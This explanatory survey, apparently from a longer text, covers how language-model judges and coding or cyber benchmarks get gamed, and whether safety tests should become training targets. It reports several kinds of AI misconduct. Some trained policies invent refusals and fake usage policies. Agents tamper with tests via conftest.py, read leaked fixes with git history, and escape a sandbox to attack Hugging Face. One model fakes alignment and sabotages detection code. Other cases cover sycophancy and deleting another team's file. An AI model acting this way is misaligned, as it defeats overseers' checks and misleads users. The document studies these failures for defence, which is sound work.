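Some shared mistakes are much cruder than a preference for a certain style. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) tested language models as verifiers, with the reference answer in the prompt. Many accepted answers that contained no solution, only punctuation or a phrase that might introduce one. The team noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. If the same judge had also run the test, it would probably have given the collapsed policy a good score.

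A different judge can help a great deal here. On one set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted an average of 66% of the empty answers, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. But replacing Qwen with Llama would have made the problem worse, and larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, didn't reliably help.

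Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary training examples for a verifier. The resulting verifiers accepted almost no empty answers, and the 7-billion-parameter version still agreed closely with human graders on real ones. The fix worked because the team knew which mistake to correct.

### A policy that misled the held-out judges too

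Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with current methods. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used these models as judges in reinforcement learning. Some of the trained judges gave a score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by copying the gold judge's reasoning.

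Every policy trained with a direct-scoring judge became over-optimised: its scores from the training judge were near-perfect while its scores from the gold judge fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. When policies were trained with reasoning judges, their gold scores kept rising, steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. This would have counted as a success by the usual standard, which is that scores from a held-out judge also improve.

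The team then read more than 100 of the answers. Asked for a short essay on the habits of successful people, a trained Llama 3.1 8B model refused, invented a usage policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. All the other answers the team read were much the same. The team rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to warn against this pattern, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

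The strategy also worked on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, which uses different prompts, a different judge (GPT-4.1) and comparisons between two answers instead of single scores. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, nearly level with o3 on both. Its answers included made-up requirements that they met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

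A training judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict how highly the gold judge would rate the resulting policies. The 14-billion-parameter direct-scoring judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect), yet only the reasoning judge produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Reasoning judges that had not copied the gold judge's reasoning produced the usual over-optimisation. The more closely a training judge imitates the gold judge, the more likely it seems that a policy that exploits the first will also exploit the second. That would explain the gold judge's scores but not GPT-4.1's, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

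The Qwen-based policies did not score as high on Arena-Hard, so this outcome is not inevitable. Both held-out judges are also old, and newer ones may detect this trick.

### How much independence a different judge adds

Judges make many of the same errors even when nobody has trained a policy against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

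$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. With the same φ, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, when independence would predict fewer than one. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

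Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the panel's shared "errors" may be shared readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on pairs of answers from RewardBench, where such disagreement should matter less.

Training can push a policy towards these shared errors. In Zhou's main experiment, a Qwen3-4B model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its answers without a reference, and trained on its verdicts. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other judges grade the wrong answers from before and after training.

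| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% |

A developer who tested with any of these judges would have seen an improvement that didn't exist. It would have looked about a third as large with Llama as with the training judge, so changing the judge reduced the error but didn't remove it. Using the three-family panel as the reward didn't solve the problem either. The policy learned to write answers that all three judges accepted, and a fourth judge, not used in training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

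Zhou's experiment made the problem as visible as possible by having the policy answer without step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is right 20% of the time leaves room for a gap of 80 points. When the policy reasoned step by step, it began at 84% correct, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. A shared judge therefore does the most harm on tasks that the policy usually fails, which are also the tasks where developers most want to see progress.

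Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found less overlap between judges. Small Qwen2.5 policies trained on the same kind of maths problems, with a separate, fixed judge supplying the reward. The judge accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. In one accepted answer, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy adds these up to 31. With a reward for correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5 points, so the judge was to blame there. (The smaller policy made no clear gain with either reward.)

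Wang then showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. Those that misled the smallest Qwen judge had little effect on Llama, while those that misled the two larger ones partly succeeded. Perhaps a weak judge makes many mistakes that other judges don't share, while a wrong answer that misleads a stronger judge is hard for any judge to spot. If so, improving the training judge makes over-optimisation slower but also harder for a second judge to detect. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one task, small models and a single Llama judge.

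Changing what the judge did, rather than which model it was, helped most in Zhou's experiments. Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the result, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The second method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare. On programming tasks, it helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one worse. *JuryProbe* (2026) does something similar for factual claims. It estimates when a panel's agreement is unreliable and sends those claims to be checked against evidence.

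### What human checks add

Human annotators also make mistakes, but they share fewer of them with each other than the models do. By Kohli's measure, the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

A small sample of human ratings can show whether a judge is good enough for a particular purpose. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used one judge for the rewards and another to rate how harmful the policies' answers were. All three also rated 150 answers themselves without seeing the second judge's scores. That judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.786 against 0.807), but it rated harmful advice as less harmful than they did. They therefore use it to track changes during training, not to establish how safe an answer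 is.

Sometimes a gain holds up when a different judge measures it. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used judges from one model family to improve an agent's prompts. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.069 according to those judges and 0.129 according to Claude Opus 4.8, which is from another family. Blind human labels showed that the original judge was mildly lenient, mostly because it accepted sources that were on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Rewriting a prompt is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, which may be why the gain held up.

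Human labels are expensive, and a judge can replace only some of them. Kohli cites a proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for the strongest models, because no stronger judge exists for them.

Reading a few answers takes less work than rating hundreds, and it can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure. The fake refusals in the reasoning-judge study were so consistent that five answers would have been enough to notice them. But if an exploit appears in only 1% of answers, a reader needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. The reader also has to check the answers, since Zhou cites research in which models learned through RLHF to mislead human evaluators. For example, someone skimming the problem about the children's pictures could easily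 miss that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41.

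## How do models exploit automatic graders?

A model can exploit a grader that only runs tests through flaws in the tests or in the place where they run, but not through confident writing. A coding agent usually works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where it can read files, run commands and edit code, and the grader then tests whatever the agent leaves there. If the tests cover only a few cases, or the solution is somewhere in the sandbox, the agent can pass without doing the task. People call this reward hacking even when the model isn't being trained and the "reward" is only a benchmark score.

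### The same flaw in a test and in training

Suppose a policy uses some exploit in 1% of its attempts at each of two tasks. As in the section on reward-model accuracy, the policy chooses from a short list of answers, and each answer's logit changes at the rate π(y)(r(y) − V), where V is the average reward. The grader gives 1 to both the honest solution and the exploit.

| | Honest solution | Exploit | Benchmark score | Rate for honest solution | Rate for exploit |
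|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | 20% | 1% | 21% | +0.158 | +0.008 |
| Harder task | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% | +0.001 | +0.010 |

The exploit adds one point to the benchmark score on both tasks. In training on the easier task, the honest solution gains twenty times as fast as the exploit, so the flaw does little damage. On the harder task, the exploit gains ten times as fast as the honest solution, and the policy learns to cheat.

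The formula treats every answer as separate, so it probably underestimates the problem. A trick that rewrites the test results works on every task with the same grader, while a real fix is specific to one bug. A policy that learns the trick on hard tasks can then use it on easy ones.

People who build and buy training environments consistently told Barber and Denain that robustness against reward hacking was an environment's most important quality, even though models had become better at avoiding such hacking over the previous year.

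### Finding the published answer

SWE-bench takes its bugs from real projects, so the human fix for each one is public. The sandbox's copy of the project can include the record of later changes. An early report of the problem, quoted in Feedbagel's *SWE Bench Verified Evaluation Loopholes Allow Agents to Access Future Repository State*, describes agents running `git log --all`, which lists changes from the whole history, including the fix. SWE-bench's maintainers closed the leak, but people kept using older copies of the software.

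IQuestLab released an open coding model with a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Readers of the published transcripts noticed that the model searched the repository's history in about 24% of its runs. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, according to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review of the model.

The model took suspicious actions in 24% of runs, but the correction is only 5.2 points. With one run for each of the 500 tasks, that is 120 runs and 26 tasks. In most of the 120 runs, the model either found nothing useful or could have fixed the bug anyway, so a count of suspicious actions is a poor measure of how much a score depends on them.

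In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) measured how much agents' success depends on answers planted in their sources. Agents answered 135 questions under three conditions: with the normal sources, with an added source that contained the correct answer, and with a matching source that contained a wrong one. They succeeded 19 to 26 percentage points more often with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one. Planting the correct answer also hid a real difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B with the normal sources, but 0.6 points lower when both could find the answer.

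Cybersecurity benchmarks are especially vulnerable to cheating, because their solutions are often online and the task is to break into systems. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 such tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. They searched the web for published solutions, read answer files in the evaluation software and probed the container they were running in. The harshest anti-cheating prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure. Four models, however, cheated more when warned.

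Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating on cyber tasks by all five frontier models it tested, and that most of them wouldn't admit it when asked.

The worst known case did damage outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

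To prevent this on SWE-bench, Epoch AI deletes all repository history after the date of the bug report and gives the agent no network access. Cutting off network access won't work for tasks that require searching the web.

### Fitting the tests or changing them

An agent that can see the tests can write code that works only for those tests. If a test expects a function to return False for 7, the agent can add a line that returns False whenever the input is 7. It can also count calls to a function and return a different value on the second call, or create an object that compares equal to anything.

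Other exploits leave the program unchanged and interfere with how it is tested. The crudest is to edit or delete a failing test. A subtler one relies on pytest, a common testing program for Python, which automatically loads any file it finds named `conftest.py`. In SWE-bench, nine lines in such a file could change every failed test to a pass.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) distinguish this kind of tampering from leakage in machine learning tasks, where an agent has to train a model and report its test score. Tampering here means changing the code that computes the score, and leakage means training on the test data. Their benchmark records file changes and file access to catch both. The two need different fixes because making the scoring script read-only stops the tampering but doesn't prevent an agent from reading the test labels.

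### Tests that nobody can honestly pass

It is hard to tell from a passing score whether an agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this with coding tasks that cannot be passed honestly. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, with tests that a language model altered to contradict the written description. The "one-off" version has one wrong expected value, while the "conflicting" version has two tests that require different results for the same input. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept only tasks where both the original human fix and an empty change failed the altered tests, which left 349 in each version. LiveCodeBench supplied another 103.

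Agents were told to follow the description, not to edit the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong, so a pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because finding a shortcut through a large codebase also requires some understanding of the code.

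Small changes to the set-up had large effects:

- **Wording.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. On SWE-bench the difference was much smaller, 66% against 54%.
- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered honest performance. Read-only tests kept honest performance up and stopped the editing, which was the main method of the Claude models. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, so it helped less with them.
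- **A way out.** When agents could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Repeated attempts.** Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests. It cannot do both when they conflict, so some of the 92% reflects reasonable guesses about which one the user meant. The rates under the strict instructions are better evidence of misbehaviour.

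### Shortcuts that an agent could ignore

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested agents that did have an honest option. Each agent had to build a model that predicts a number or a label from a table of data, and to get the best score on a public test set. In one of the three tasks, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and its target is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

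Here x is the vector of the row's 50 features, and b<sub>e</sub> is an offset specific to entity e that can't be predicted from those features. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can recover b<sub>e</sub> by averaging the entity's training targets. This doesn't work on a hidden test with new entities. In the second task, near-copies of test rows are deliberately included in the training data. In the third, the labels are random, with two equally likely values, so any score that stays above 50% must come from fitting the public test labels.

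Seven agents each had 180 runs, and two language models judged whether the submitted solution was a hack. The judges called it a hack in 57.1% of their verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. Across all agents, the rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

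The results depend heavily on the definition of cheating. Under their instructions, the judges counted ordinary optimisation as hacking if the result did well on the public test and badly on the hidden one. Averaging each entity's past values is normal practice for predictions about existing customers, and an agent in the basic condition had no warning that the hidden test would contain new entities. A standard nearest-neighbour method would exploit the near-copies without anyone intending it. The definition was lenient on the coin flips. Agents often read the test labels and used them to compare models, which the instructions forbade, but the judges didn't count this unless it showed in the final submission.

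Half of the runs included a rule warning against relying on duplicates and overlapping entities. The rule reduced the hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and the second figure is more serious because those agents had been warned. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points.

Prasad and colleagues also report that most agents showed awareness of the shortcut when they used it, but this did not always include questioning whether it was valid. DeepSeek described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35% of its hacking runs but still submitted the solution.

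### Rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives 20 models ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%.

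In the design Faisal describes, the scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The uncertainty ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order among the best few models is unreliable, but the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

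Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.1% on BaitBench and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% here, but the tests are too different for the gap to show that Anthropic nearly solved the problem in a few months.

| Study | Is there an honest way to succeed? | What counts as cheating |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | No | Passing the altered tests |
| BaitBench | Yes in two tasks, with a lower public score | A submission that exploits the shortcut or fails on new data |
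| Gray Swan | The tasks are ordinary ones | Tampering, defeating the purpose or crossing a boundary |
| Kouremetis | Yes, but the tasks are hard | Looking up or stealing the answer |

The denominators also differ. In Kouremetis's study, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, but these were only 15.4% of all attempts (41.5% passed, and 26.1% passed without cheating).

Studies also disagree about how to detect cheating. ImpossibleBench needs no judge, since passing its tests proves that the model cheated. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read the transcripts, the models recognised 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little to it. Its problems also came from LiveCodeBench, so the two results are consistent.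 Judges do well on short programs but miss a lot of cheating in large codebases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids judges by planting exploits that a program can detect, but that program may miss exploits the agent invents.

### What else a model learns when cheating pays

Cheating can spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

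When a model is rewarded for an exploit during training, its weights change. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes the concern that a model rewarded for harmless exploits might also cheat where the harm is serious.

Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The team taught a pretrained model about ways to exploit graders, through synthetic documents or its prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's production coding environments that they knew were exploitable. The model learned the exploits, including the `conftest.py` trick. It also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning privately about others, though the training had never rewarded any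 of these behaviors. When given work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but much of its misbehaviour on agentic tasks remained. Three other measures worked better: preventing the model from hacking, using more varied prompts in safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked in over 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The team's explanation is that the model learns during pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding it for forbidden cheating encourages bad conduct generally, and that permitting the cheating breaks this association.

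Inoculation doesn't fix the grader. The policy still collects reward for tasks it hasn't done, so the developer is left with a useless training score and a model that hasn't learned to program any better. Inoculation makes most sense as a precaution against loopholes that nobody has found yet. The experiment also doesn't show how often normal training goes this wrong, because the team chose vulnerable environments and told the model about the exploits. Faisal reports that Anthropic research from August 2026 again found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

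### Would a maintainer merge it?

Tests are also a narrow standard for honest work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. FrontierCode 2.0, a 2026 benchmark from the coding company Cognition, uses the broader standard of whether the project's maintainer would merge the change. No competent maintainer would merge code that passes a test by treating the number 7 as a special case.

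Asking maintainers to grade every change would take too long for training. If a maintainer needed five minutes per change, the 9.2 million grades in one pass of the *DeepSeekMath* run would take about 770,000 hours. A developer would have to train or prompt a model to predict the maintainer's decision, which would bring back the weaknesses of a learned judge. ImpossibleBench gives an example of how such a judge could fail. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred outdated settings, contrary to the task, and justified this as "backward compatibility". The monitoring model judged the explanation plausible and did not flag the code.

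A safer design keeps the tests as a condition and adds the judge on top, so that a change earns nothing unless it passes, and loses points if the judge flags it as an exploit. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure 0 and a flagged change −c, and the judge catches a given exploit with probability d. On average the exploit earns

$$(1-d) - d\,c$$

which is below zero only if c > (1 − d)/d. At the 65% detection rate that Zhong and colleagues measured at best on SWE-bench, a penalty of 0.54 is enough, and at 42% it has to be 1.38. Honest work pays little for this. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions and c is 1.5, an honest pass still earns 0.95 − 0.075 ≈ 0.88.

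The judge's detection rate, d, tends to fall during training, because training reinforces whichever exploits the judge misses. If the judge catches an exploit only 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed 9, which would cut the average reward for honest passes to 0.5. A merge standard could therefore probably improve a training reward for a while, particularly on tasks that the policy can often solve honestly. On tasks that it almost never solves, even an exploit that rarely succeeds may yield more reward than anything else the policy can do, so the developer would do better to fix the sandbox or drop the task.

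## Should tests of honesty and safety be used as training targets?

Suppose a model lies in 40% of test scenarios in which a user pressures it. The developer trains the model on similar scenarios until the rate falls to 5%. The test result would be the same whether the model had become more honest or had only learned how to answer this kind of question.

The case for training on tests of honesty and safety is that a fault harms users for as long as it stays in a released model, and tests make it easier to fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that many such faults already have public benchmarks, and that the slow part is a researcher's cycle of proposing, running and checking fixes. Software can do much of this work if it has a score to improve. For example, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent,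 described in *A3*, that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one kind of jailbreak with very little human help.

The case against training on these tests is that the developer may no longer be able to tell when the model is dishonest or unsafe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways that automated safety research could fail. In the first, nobody finds a solution and everybody knows it. In the second, the results look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, so the developer is wrongly confident that the model is safe. A good score on a safety test that the developer has trained on can give the same false confidence.

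### Retrain the model or start again?

Suppose 20% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and a test catches 90% of these without ever flagging an honest one. A developer who discards every flagged model and starts again until one passes ends up with a deceptive model 2.4% of the time (0.02 / 0.82). Suppose another developer trains the flagged models until they pass, which makes half of them honest and leaves the other half deceptive but able to pass. This developer ends up with a deceptive model 11% of the time (the 2% that the test missed plus the 9% that learned to pass).

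That is still much better than 20%, and it uses far less compute than repeating whole training runs. But it is better than starting again only if it truly repairs about 98% of the flagged models.

Discarding flagged models is less practical when nearly every training run produces the fault. Most chatbots flatter users to some extent, so a developer who discarded every model flagged for flattery would have nothing to release. Training on tests therefore makes most sense for common faults that are easy to see. For a rare fault that a model might conceal, such as deliberate deception, the test is more useful for detecting the fault than for training against it.

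### What would show a real repair?

Testing the model in situations unlike the training scenarios can distinguish between the two explanations. In the opening example, the model would fail two or three of 50 new scenarios if the repair were real, and about 20 if it were specific to the test. Counting the failures is easy, but it is hard to find scenarios that differ enough from the training ones and still involve the same fault.

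| Evidence | If the repair is real | If it is specific to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Another test of the same fault, in a new format | The score improves there too | The score hardly changes |
| Long conversations with someone trying to provoke the fault | Failures stay rare | Failures return as the conversation moves away from the test |
| Scenarios that the model doesn't recognise as tests | Failures are as rare as in the obvious tests | Failures are more common |
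| Different kinds of user | Failures are rare with all of them | Failures persist with users unlike those in the test |

An experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues shows why the last row matters. They rewarded 11 models for satisfying simulated users, half of whom wanted approval for a harmful choice. A Llama model told a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model, who was thinking of smoking to stay thin, to "go for it". When a stressed new parent was tempted to smoke, it suggested healthier ways to cope. A test containing only cautious users like the parent would have missed the harmful advice.

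Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether seven existing safety benchmarks predicted which models would learn to exploit users in this way, and found that they mostly didn't. A discrimination benchmark had significant correlations in two of the three environments, but in opposite directions. The best predictor of the seven was a sycophancy benchmark. In the environment where users asked a general chatbot for advice, models that scored as less sycophantic learned less of the harmful behaviour (a correlation of −0.87). But more capable models learned more of it (a correlation of 0.90), so the sycophancy benchmark may partly have measured capability. A safety benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to later behaviour even when nobody has trained on it.

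### Ten failures in small models

Chen and colleagues tested how far training towards safety benchmarks generalizes. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten failures in small open models of up to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, hallucination and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, and saw each other's results on a shared leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

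The agents were trying to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. They knew the benchmarks' names and the untrained model's scores, but never saw a test item. For each benchmark b, the study measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which penalises uneven improvement. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. A method that left any benchmark at or below its starting score got zero overall. The team also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

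Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about and couldn't access. The top method on the leaderboard improved this held-out score for all ten failures. The team then took the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it in two more ways. First, they used it to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains carried over. Second, they tested trained models with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations and rates the model's behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

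The Petri results are the best evidence that a repair is real, because nobody had used them to choose a method. The results on larger models show that a method doesn't depend on a quirk of one small model, but a method that only taught the format of a test could also transfer to a larger model.

Two side experiments provide more evidence about when a repair generalises. In the first, the agents worked towards a single benchmark, and the improvement did not carry over to other tests. In the second, the team accepted only methods that a judge considered novel. These scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary methods. Under Petri, however, the novel method was much better than the ordinary one at reducing power seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy. Two methods with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a good deal in how well they repair the fault.

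The team found cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten of these, the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and none of the ten reached the top three on a leaderboard. In most of the others, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

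Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would go through. They did try the approach on one commercial model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training it on about 2,400 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5 raised its Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Petri was the training target this time, so the 65% lacks the independent check that made the small-model results convincing.

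### Models that recognise a test

In the work on Opus and other large models, the team rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. Without this rule, a method could improve the score by teaching the model to spot tests. Suppose a model is honest whenever it thinks it is being tested and otherwise lies 40% of the time. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it lies in 8% of tests and 38% of real conversations. Training that raised its recognition of tests to 95% would cut the measured rate of lying to 2% without making it any more honest with users.

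The rule depends on measuring whether a model recognises a test, and a model may do so without showing it. Chen and colleagues suggest making tests harder to recognise. A program would take a few transcripts of a newly found failure and build realistic scenarios that reliably provoke it. Training against a monitor carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

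### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The lack of a safety test can lead to harm before anyone considers training on one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

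OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. The GPT-4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first explanation, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

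A small example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a balanced answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the balanced answer is ahead by 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10. If their weight rises to 50% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.10.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In such trials OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the model was partly tested on the same user approval it had been trained to earn. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt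 slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said that problems such as deception or an unreliable personality could now block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned an optional early trial for users and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. Using the new evaluations as rewards too would probably make the model less sycophantic, but OpenAI would then need other tests to check whether the next update had brought sycophancy back in a different form.

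### A speed limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, the same problem came up over a measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by *perplexity* and use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of T tokens,

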